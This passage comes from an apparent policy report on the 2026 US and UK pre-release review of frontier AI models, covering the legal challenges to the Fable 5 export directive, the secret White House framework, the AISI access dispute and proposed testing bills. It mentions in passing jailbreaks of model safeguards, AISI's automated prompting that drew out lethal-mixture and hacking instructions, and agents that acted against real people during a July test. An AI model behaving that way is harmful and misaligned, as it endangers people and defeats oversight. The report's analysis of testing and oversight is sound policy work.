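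But *Regents* applied the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which American courts review most agency decisions, and export controls are largely exempt from it. Under section 4821(a) of Title 50 of the US Code, functions under the export control statute "shall not be subject to" the act's main provisions on procedure and judicial review, with narrow exceptions. So Commerce didn't have to consult anyone before sending the letter, and a court could not set the letter aside under that act for ignoring reliance interests.

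Section 5(c) still blocks a claim that officials broke the order itself, for example by taking up a complaint outside the framework the order had promised. Section 3(c) does not help a developer either, because its bar on licensing does not affect export law. Commerce could therefore impose a licence ten days after the president had disclaimed one without technically contradicting him. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticised the administration for bypassing its own order to use "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". That criticism is fair, but it does not amount to a legal claim.

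### What a court could still review

The exemption still allows *ultra vires* review, in which a court asks whether an agency has acted wholly outside its powers. Katsas (2022) describes how narrow this review is in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. The Commerce Department had restricted exports to a spinning mill in Xinjiang over alleged forced labour. The mill argued that the relevant section of the statute did not mention human rights.

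To win, the mill had to show that Congress had excluded review only by implication, that no other procedure was available, and that Commerce had plainly broken a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. It failed to show the last. The statute also lets the secretary take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit, and the court gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy. Katsas quoted an earlier decision that called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt that is unlikely to succeed.

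Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US over the directive. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the directive went beyond the export control statute. The statutory argument has some merit. Harvard Law Review pointed out that Commerce's letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by listed countries, yet it restricted every foreign national and identified no such use.

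But the decision in *Changji Esquel* counters much of this. The court doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever count as ultra vires. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it. The mill had made a similar argument from a pending bill, and the court gave it no weight. Rozenshtein considered the government's legal framework at least "facially plausible".

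Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for actions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court struck down tariffs imposed under emergency powers in February, and *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the doctrine as central to that case. The doctrine may be Legion's best argument, though a temporary restriction on two products is much smaller than tariffs on most of the world's goods. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for a court to order.

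A developer's more realistic claims concern procedure and motive. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) arose after the president ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that the Constitution entitled the company to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply. Anthropic, which says it received no details, could try the same argument. The government would reply that Ralls already owned its wind farms, whereas nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, as the Supreme Court held in 1904. According to the D.C. Circuit (2026), the drone maker DJI similarly complained that the defence secretary had twice listed it as a Chinese military company without advance notice.

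Motive matters because the Constitution forbids officials to punish a company for its speech, even by using powers they otherwise have. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind the separate Pentagon designation "slim" and found unconstitutional retaliation. That September, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks denied the Fable directive was connected to the Pentagon dispute. If Anthropic could prove a connection, it might well win because of the retaliation, but the testers' silence would be at most a piece of evidence.

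### Legitimate expectation in Britain

English law gives people who rely on officials more protection than American law does. Under the doctrine of *legitimate expectation*, courts can hold a public body to a promise or an established practice. No British authority restricted Fable 5, but suppose a minister had ordered Anthropic to withdraw it in June, after AISI had tested it and made no objection.

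The usual starting point is *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting* (1989). Underwriting agents had informally asked tax officials how they would treat the gains on certain bonds, and later unsuccessfully challenged the Revenue when it taxed the gains differently. Lord Justice Bingham held that a statement binds the Revenue only if it is "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". The taxpayer must also disclose everything relevant, including that he wants a considered ruling and how he intends to use it.

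Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, won her case against her health authority. It had persuaded her and a few other patients to move to a new facility, Mardon House, by promising that they could live there for as long as they chose. Five years later, the authority decided to close Mardon House. The Court of Appeal held in 1999 that breaking the promise was so unfair that it amounted to an abuse of power, and that saving money did not justify it. The promise was explicit, was made to a handful of people, and concerned their home.

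*Bancoult (No 2)* (2008) is closer to a dispute about national security. Britain had removed the people of the Chagos Islands to make way for an American base. In 2000 the foreign secretary announced that the government would let them return to the outer islands, but in 2004 it reimposed the ban. The House of Lords held, by three to two, that the announcement was not a clear promise of resettlement. The majority also thought that defence and cost would have justified breaking such a promise.

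AISI's silence about Fable 5 doesn't fit the first of these cases. Its standing disclaimers about safety and release decisions are clearly relevant qualifications. It also told Anthropic about what mattered most, a jailbreak that AISI was still extending.

Silence could count as part of an established practice. The Supreme Court accepted in *Gaines-Cooper* (2011) that a practice can create an expectation if it is so clear, widespread and well known that it carries a commitment to follow it. If AISI warned every developer of every serious objection before launch, and everyone in the industry knew it, a developer might come to expect a warning. But AISI keeps its dealings with each company secret, which makes such a practice hard to prove. Even then, the developer would have an expectation only of being warned, not of being left alone. National security can override even that expectation, as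 it did in 1984, when the House of Lords let ministers ban trade unions at the signals agency GCHQ without the consultation that staff had come to expect.

AISI's lack of power is another obstacle to relying on it. A 2003 case concerned an informer, known as Bloggs 61, whom the Prison Service decided to move out of a protected unit even though police had allegedly assured him that he would serve his sentence there. The Court of Appeal held that the police could not make commitments on the Prison Service's behalf. AISI belongs to the science department, while other parts of government handle export licences and investment controls. A clear written assurance from AISI might therefore bind its own department, but probably not the ministers who could restrict a model.

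### Regimes that settle the matter in writing

Governments review many private decisions before they take effect, and in older fields a statute usually specifies what the result means.

| Regime | If the reviewer does nothing | What can reopen the matter |
|---|---|---|
| US merger review | The companies may merge when the waiting period ends | Almost anything: the agencies can still sue later |
| US foreign-investment review | The investor has no protection without written clearance | After clearance, mainly false information or a serious breach of agreed conditions |
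| US drug approval | The company may not sell the drug | New evidence about safety or effectiveness, normally after a hearing |
| Frontier models, June 2026 | The developer may release the model, as it could have anyway | No published rule |

Merger review is the closest parallel to non-objection. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually 30 days. If the agencies do nothing, the companies may go ahead, but under 15 U.S.C. 18a(i) a failure to act does not bar any later proceeding. The commission investigated Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and allowed it, then sued to undo the purchase in 2020. The earlier review did not stop the commission from bringing the case, though it lost at trial in 2025 because the judge found that it had not proved a current monopoly.

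If the merger rule had applied to Fable 5, officials could still have acted after 9 June, but they would have had to prove their case in litigation. Anthropic would have seen most of the evidence and had a chance to answer it.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) offers much more protection. When it clears an investment in writing, the parties get a "safe harbour", and the committee can reopen the deal on its own initiative only in limited cases, mainly if someone gave it false or misleading information or seriously broke an agreed condition. Under such a rule, written clearance would have protected Fable 5 from Amazon's finding unless Anthropic had misled the testers, and nobody has published evidence that it did.

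Getting that protection can take longer than the 30 days in Trump's order. A full CFIUS review can take 45 days, with another 45 for an investigation and 15 for the president. The parties can instead file a short form, to which the committee responds within 30 days. It may reply that it cannot reach a conclusion on the short form alone, which lawyers have nicknamed the "shrug". The parties may complete the deal after a shrug, but they get no safe harbour. Fable 5 went on sale without even a written notice that the government had reached no conclusion.

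A safe harbour suits investments better than models, because reviewers can mostly establish an investor's identity and a factory's location at the time of the review. With a model, someone may invent a new jailbreak a month after the review, so a rule that excluded new technical evidence would be reckless.

Drug approval handles this better. A company needs permission to sell a drug, and the Food and Drug Administration can withdraw that permission if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or doesn't work. The company normally gets notice and a chance of a hearing first. The agency approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A later trial failed to show a benefit, and the agency proposed withdrawing approval in 2020 and did so in 2023. If a drug poses an imminent hazard, the health secretary can suspend approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards, as happened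 with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

If the drug rules had applied in June 2026, the government could have acted on Amazon's report through either an ordinary withdrawal or an emergency suspension. An ordinary withdrawal is far too slow for a cyberattack. For an emergency suspension, officials would have had to establish an imminent hazard, which would have been difficult if Anthropic is right that small, widely available models could reproduce everything in the report.

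### Written findings

A letter of a page or two at the end of each test would clear up much of the confusion. It could record which version the testers had and for how long, which weaknesses remained unfixed, which agencies had seen the results, and whether any of those agencies wanted the developer to wait. In Fable's case, such a letter would have shown whether CAISI had tested the launch safeguards and whether the NSA had an objection, two points on which the only accounts still come from unnamed sources.

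The same discipline could apply to restrictions. In a law review comment on export listings written before the Fable case, Moloney (2025) urged Commerce to cite the specific statutory provisions behind its national security concerns. Lutnick's letter cited provisions but did not connect them to anything Fable 5 had done. Secrecy limits what officials can disclose, but they could brief cleared staff at the company and give everyone else a summary.

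In June, however, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. CAISI could still write privately to developers, but customers such as Legion would then have to rely on the developer's account of the letter. The developer would have an incentive to describe it favorably.

### A stated meaning for silence

The government could also announce in advance what its silence means. It could say that silence means nothing, as in merger review. This would disappoint developers, but it would stop them and their customers from treating silence as approval. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) pointed out that the order does not even specify what happens if a developer declines to take part, so officials have plenty of room to define these terms.

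The absence of an objection would be more useful if it meant that, on a given date, the agencies with power to restrict the model had seen the results and knew of no reason to ask for a delay. They would remain free to act later, but BIS, the NSA and CAISI would have to talk to one another before launch. An agency would also find it embarrassing to act three days later on something it had known all along.

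Overworked testers might object by default when they ran out of time. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30, and a centre that small, facing a deadline for every major release, would soon start giving perfunctory answers. The government could reduce the problem by limiting the statement to the few models with the most dangerous capabilities and letting testers answer that they had not finished. AISI's warning about its "compressed testing window" was an answer of that kind, and a developer that launched after receiving it would do so at its own risk.

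### Reopening only on new evidence

The remaining proposal is that, once the government has said it has no objection, it should restrict the model only on evidence it did not have before. Anthropic's June statement, summarised by MLex (2026), attributed the directive to the government's learning of the Amazon report. Under this proposal, the government could have acted after launch on that report, which did not exist on 9 June, but not on AISI's jailbreak, which did.

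Requiring only that the evidence be new would be too easy to satisfy, because researchers find new jailbreaks all the time and Anthropic had predicted that they would. The evidence should also show a materially greater danger than testers had already accepted. Amazon's technique would fail this test if, as Anthropic says, it exposed no abilities that weaker models lack, but would pass easily if it unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, as officials told Fox Business. Because accounts can conflict in this way, a rule about new evidence needs somebody to check the evidence quickly.

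Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review for this purpose. Testers who already know the model would check one specific claim against their earlier results, and could then order a temporary measure proportionate to the danger. They might require a patch and closer monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, and restricted access for a serious one. The government would bear the burden of proof, and would have to issue a written determination within 30 days or the order would lapse. A court could review the determination.

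If such a procedure had existed in June, testers who started on the Thursday evening when Jassy called Bessent would have finished by Sunday evening. Fable 5 might have stayed available over that weekend with a known weakness in its safeguards. Little would have gone wrong if the weakness was as small as Anthropic claims. But three days would have been too long to leave the model available if the weakness was as serious as officials claimed, so the procedure would need a power to suspend access during the check. That power would closely resemble the letter of 12 June, except that the government would have to give its reasons and the suspension would expire automatically.

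The protection should also depend on the developer's candour, as it does in *MFK* and at CFIUS. A company that hid a known weakness from testers could not complain if they later changed their minds. The protection should cover only the version they tested, so a developer that loosens a classifier or gives the model new tools after launch could not rely on the government's earlier silence for the changed version.

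## August to December 2026: an unpublished framework, access for Britain and the testers' independence

Trump's June order gave officials until 1 August 2026 to write the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. On 3 August a White House official announced that they had finished on time. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

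The order had assigned the work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, but White House cyber officials seem to have had the most influence on the result. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) credits them with finalising the outline, and the Office of the National Cyber Director hosted the companies' briefing on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. But Semafor reported on the day of the briefing that these three companies and Meta had still not seen the details, so the draft was probably an earlier or incomplete version.

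Staff from Microsoft and Nvidia also attended. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that "a variety of smaller companies" did too. But a source told her colleague at Fortune that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself.

By then the government was already reviewing models without a written framework. It had worked closely with OpenAI before the public launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and on 21 July Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

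### What leaked from the briefing

The public knows the framework's contents only through people who were briefed on it and then talked to reporters. They told Axios that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework did not clearly define the last two terms. The June order covered models that passed a classified threshold for hacking. The August definition could be broader, because a model can also threaten national security by helping someone make a biological weapon, but it is narrower in that it excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.

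Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pointed out that this exclusion covers the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. Chinese developers would hardly have volunteered for an American review anyway, and US testers can download their models after release. The exclusion matters more for American open models, because only a review before release could prevent harm from them.

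Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This avoids the problem the two institutes had in 2024 with an early, faulty version of o1. But testers will then find faults when a delay is most expensive, and the company's staff may already have been using the model for months.

During the review, which can last up to 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan understood this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the framework addresses the use of unreleased models inside the company, a risk that the order had ignored, but a developer could lose much of the use of its best model for a month. The phrase could instead refer only to the copy that the government is testing, in which case the rule would barely affect the developer.

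Officials from several agencies would carry out the review. This could prevent a repeat of June, when the NSA reportedly pressed for export controls on Anthropic while the company, by its own account, heard no objection. It could also leave a developer with no one who can give it a final answer.

The sources did not identify the "trusted partners" that would get models early. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* had cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their lists of early customers. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". Both statements could be true, since approving a customer list differs from approving a release, though the difference is small for a model like Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use.

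### Deciding whether to take part

A developer that wasn't at the briefing has to decide whether to submit a model without knowing the terms. In a hypothetical case where each day of delay costs the developer $1 million and a forced withdrawal like Fable 5's would cost $200 million, a full 30-day review costs $30 million. Taking part then pays only if it lowers the chance of a withdrawal by at least 15 percentage points. To estimate that reduction, the developer would need to know what the government does with a bad result and whether a good one offers any protection.

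The companies at the briefing may have learned this, although nobody has reported that the framework makes any such promise. Companies that weren't there can only guess, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described an industry worry that they would stay out because they knew too little about the process. That would also be bad for the government, which can't review an unreleased model unless a company submits it.

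Many smaller developers would probably not qualify anyway because their models are less advanced, according to Axios' sources. Companies that work with open models told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit them, and some feared losing customers to "government-approved" closed models. The government says it does not approve models, but customers can't read the framework to check what a review means.

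Critics from different political camps objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations rejected "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

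### The argument for secrecy

Security is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. Developers who knew the tasks could train a model on them, which would make its score worthless. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the tasks which kinds of attack the NSA fears. Publishing the threshold would also create risks, since a developer could keep its model just below it and a foreign government could work out which models on sale the NSA considers dangerous.

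The argument is weaker for the framework, which explains how companies and officials deal with each other. Some parts, such as the details of how the government stores an unreleased model, could help a thief. It is hard to see how a spy would benefit from knowing the definition of a covered model, the deadline for an answer or the developer's right to reply. CFIUS, which reviews foreign investments, also handles secret evidence, but its procedures are public.

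The framework is unclassified, although the order classifies the benchmark and Axios reported that the threshold is classified too. When asked about this, the White House official said only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", and did not claim that publication would be dangerous. Semafor reported that officials also told companies they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

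The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it, and in October, when Conner complained about the missing terms. The White House does not appear to have released it since.

### Washington asks to go first

The June order did not specify whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, and the British government did not answer Axios' questions about it in August (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The UK's AISI still had good access at that point. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Sandle of Reuters that the institute had received almost every frontier model before deployment.

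In early September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) described this as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. It was the first time since regular cooperation began, but Anthropic had reportedly not shared Claude 3 before its release in early 2024 either.

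Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and was existing policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

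If this was existing policy, it had not stopped AISI from testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September with the institute's findings in the system card. American testers may have finished with that model before AISI received it, or the administration may have started applying the policy strictly only afterwards.

Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment on the request. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it had said that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to include international partners as quickly as possible. The wording suggests that Anthropic wanted the model to be more widely available.

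The White House's request was not binding, but Anthropic could hardly ignore it, because Lutnick had reserved the right in a June letter to reimpose export controls on its models if circumstances changed. OpenAI is not known to have received a similar letter, but it had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

It is unclear how many models the request affected. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get access to test the companies' new models, and linked this to those releases. All three models were public before Politico's story appeared, so AISI could have tested them as an ordinary customer. But it would have had to do so with the safeguards on, without the developers' help and too late to influence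 the launch.

The administration has a reasonable but limited case for going first. A government that learns early of a model's new hacking skill can repair its own networks before anyone else uses the model. But AISI tests models for a close ally, so giving it a model adds to the danger mainly if the institute leaks the model or loses control of it. AISI had given Washington some reason to worry in July, when agents in one of its tests acted against real people. The official quoted by Politico did not mention the incident.

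The gain in security may also be small if the companies protect their models poorly. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that AI companies could not stop "an adversarial country from stealing the models". If he is right, a spy could steal them from the developer without going through AISI.

### Testing one after the other

Testing a model first in the United States and then in Britain takes longer than testing it in both at the same time. Suppose a developer has a nearly finished model 40 days before launch and American testers use their full 30. AISI then has ten days, which under its 2024 plan is roughly enough for the automated tests but would leave no time to follow up on the results. AISI's progress against Fable 5's safeguards showed that even a few days can matter.

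A second tester can also find what the first one missed. If each institute independently had a 50% chance of finding a given jailbreak, at least one would find it 75% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller because both teams know the same published techniques, but AISI also has some methods of its own. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile in The Star, describes AISI's red team using a custom program to send a model thousands of automated prompts until the model gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. The team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

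Comparing two sets of results can also correct the impression given by either one alone. In 2024, the American hacking results for o1 made it look like a clearer advance than the British results did.

Testing in sequence has two advantages. Fewer people handle an unreleased model at any one time, and the second team can start from the first team's results instead of repeating its tests. The second advantage depends on the Americans sharing their results. Nobody has reported that the September request included a promise to do so, or a deadline after which AISI could start.

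The public has more to lose than either government. By September, AISI was the only one of the two institutes still publishing findings about new American models. When it did not receive Mythos 5.1, outsiders no longer had a government source on how that model had performed before its release.

### The reversal of October

The administration reversed its position within three weeks of Politico's story. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again give AISI unreleased models without getting into trouble with the administration. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, relayed the report but had no immediate comment from OpenAI, Anthropic or Trump's representatives. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the change followed private lobbying by Narayan and also covered Google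 DeepMind's models.

The reversal removes an obstacle, but AISI still needs the companies' consent. Britain also learned in September that its access depends on the US government, which its agreements with companies do not bind. Neither report mentions a written agreement that would stop Washington from making the same request before the next important release.

In public, the British government responded mostly with plans for its own security. Narayan was due to give a speech on 12 October warning that the leading developers must protect their models better and could not be left to regulate themselves. The Telegraph expected him to announce stricter rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. He also planned to use frontier AI to defend government departments and to give businesses more help through the National Cyber Security Centre. None of these measures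 would give AISI access to a model that a developer withheld. In August Narayan had told Sandle that the government would consider regulation if circumstances called for it.

### The American testing centre

The centre that tests models for the US Commerce Department had lost much of its independence by the autumn. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had reportedly told CAISI, as the centre was then called, to stop publishing its reports. The administration was divided about the centre's role. Some officials thought Trump's order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had called for strengthening it a week earlier.

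The Associated Press reported on the centre again in November, after it was renamed CAISSI. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which the story as carried by ABC News did not name. Reuters had relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they agree on a reporting line to the White House.

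CAISI also had no permanent head. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has also served as acting director. The centre had still not resumed publishing, despite Senator Budd's letter in June and further questions from Congress in August.

The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his council of science advisers to report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. It did not explain why the centre had stopped publishing or who its staff now report to.

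Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has published an example. For a company that the administration dislikes, the greater danger may be that findings are skewed against it, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests. Publishing the centre's conclusions and evidence would be a useful check in both cases, because outside experts could compare them.

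Others thought the new arrangement might bring the centre more prominence and money by moving it closer to Trump. It could also help with a problem from June, when the people who tested models had no power to restrict them and, as far as outsiders can tell, little contact with those who did. If CAISSI's staff answer to the National Cyber Director, they could raise concerns with him before a launch. But an informal reporting line is a poor way to achieve this, because nobody has to record what the testers reported or what the White House did about it.

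The arrangement also gives the cyber director's office a lot of control. The office hosted the framework briefing and asked companies to keep models from AISI, and its head reportedly helped stop CAISI's publications. It may now also supervise the center's senior staff, whose results might show that the office's own policy is failing.

AISI isn't independent of ministers either. It is part of a government department, and a future government could stop its publications just as easily. For now, it publishes results that companies might prefer to keep private, and it published an account of its own failure in July.

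The two institutes also differ greatly in size:

| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Roughly 30 in all, by Rasser's estimate |
| Permanent head in November 2026 | Yes, Henry de Zoete | No |
| Publishes test results | Yes | Not since mid-2026 |

The difference in testing is smaller than the budgets suggest, because AISI also pays for outside work. It lists more than £15 million in grants for research into solutions, but does not give the period they cover. The US government can also use the NSA, whose spending on model tests is secret. But CAISSI is the main American tester for biological weapons and other dangers outside hacking, and its staff of 30 has to divide its time among every major developer.

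### The releases of October and November

Little public information exists about the autumn's new models, and most of it comes from the British side. On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published its own study of the July incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine affected runs of Mythos 5. AISI and Anthropic were clearly still working together, but on a model that AISI had received months before the September request, so the studies don't show that Anthropic had resumed sharing unreleased models.

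The evidence for OpenAI is better. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published with the model on 17 November, has a section on misalignment that AISI found. AISI must have had some version of the model before launch, no more than about five weeks after the reported reversal. No public account shows whether AISI tested GPT-6.1 Terra before OpenAI released it in October. It is also unknown whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

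No American findings on these models are public, so outsiders cannot tell which ones the government tested, for how long, or whether it asked for changes. OpenAI and Anthropic both have testing agreements with CAISSI and attended the August briefing, so the government has probably seen at least one of their autumn models.

The timetable for GPT-6.2 Astra is one clue to how strictly the framework applies. A full 30-day review ending at the launch would have begun on 18 October, but OpenAI's staff were still changing the model in early November, when they sent SecureBio updated versions 11 days before release. Either the government had less than 30 days to review the model, or the reported limits on employees' access still allowed them to work on it.

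## Proposals of 2026 to require review by law

In 2026 neither British nor American national law required a developer to give the government a model before releasing it. Politicians in both countries and two leading developers proposed to change that. Their proposals differ mainly in who tests the model, who decides whether it can be released, and what happens if the testers run out of time.

### Britain's postponed bill

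Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the AI Safety Institute, now AISI, more independence from ministers.

By August 2026 the UK government had not announced mandatory testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He also said that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In August, after agents in an AISI test had acted against real people, he defended the voluntary system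 and again declined to rule out a law.

Narayan's position was reasonable at the time, since a law would mostly have required what the companies were already doing. It looked weaker in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. But a British law might not have helped. Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations, so a law covering models released in Britain would not have applied. Parliament could instead cover any developer that does business in Britain, but under such a law Anthropic would have had to disobey either the British or the American government.

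A law would also have to specify what the testers receive. eWeek asks whether a requirement would cover only the base model or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. Fable 5, for example, has the same weights as Mythos 5 but many more safeguards, so if the law required a test of "the model", Anthropic could arguably comply by submitting either version.

### Mandatory tests without a veto

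Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in July. At least 21 days before releasing a model, a developer must give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center the model, its weights and the software needed to run it. The NSA then shares "voluntary security guidance", and the developer decides what to do with it. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) described the bill as mandatory government testing, but strictly the bill makes only access mandatory. It sets no deadline for the guidance, so a developer could release its model 21 days after handing it over even if the NSA had barely started work on it.

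The bill covers more risks than Trump's June order, which is limited to hacking. It would apply to models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. A new board of officials and outside experts would decide which capabilities qualify. Companies that run critical infrastructure could also test a model's effect on their own systems before its public release.

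A developer that did not meet the access requirement would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. Three weeks of fines at that minimum would total $2.1 million, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. The threat of having to withdraw the model is more serious. Before suing, the attorney general would have to give the developer seven days to take the model off the market and hand it to the NSA, compared with the 90 minutes the administration gave Anthropic in June.

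On 29 September Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill with a different title, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. A single objection blocks a bill under that procedure, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. The result therefore shows little about how many senators would have voted for the bill.

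OpenAI had proposed its own version of a mandatory test on 2 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, analyses each provision. Under the proposal, once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation of their capabilities and safeguards before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

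Khan argues that the deadline makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is most overloaded. Suppose, for illustration, that CAISI can do one 30-day review at a time and developers submit a new model every 15 days, about the pace of the six releases in three months that Neil Chilson cited in the spring. With a 30-day deadline, CAISI could finish reviewing the first, third and fifth models, but the other three would go out without a completed review. If release instead required CAISI's approval, CAISI would review all six, but the sixth would wait 105 days for release.

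Khan suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic release. This would help when several models arrive at once, but not if CAISI permanently lacked the capacity to review them all. In the example, CAISI can review only half as many models as it receives, so under any fixed deadline it would, in the long run, fail to review half of them in time. Hiring more staff would help more. Khan notes that a House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget, and thinks competing with the companies' salaries would be the harder problem.

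### Proposals with a power to block

Anthropic went further than OpenAI in a framework it published on 10 June alongside an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Khan, Anthropic proposed testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could "block or reverse" the deployment of models that failed. Two days later the Commerce Department's directive forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

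Anthropic could consistently support a government power to reverse deployments and object to the directive, because it says the government never gave it specific details of the problem. A law of the kind Anthropic proposed would presumably specify what counts as failing. Still, the government might have withdrawn Fable 5 under that proposal too, if Amazon's finding had counted as a failure.

Senate leaders were considering a similar power in September. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The negotiators disagreed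 about who should test the models. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte, has the most detailed text on blocking. It would require each of the largest developers to hire a private assessor, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the developer's risk management was adequate, including for models used only inside the company. The assessor would report at least every six months, but the developer would not have to wait for a report before releasing a new model.

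If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict it. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain kinds of AI behaviour. The procedure would work as follows:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time for that, the secretary must explain why in writing.
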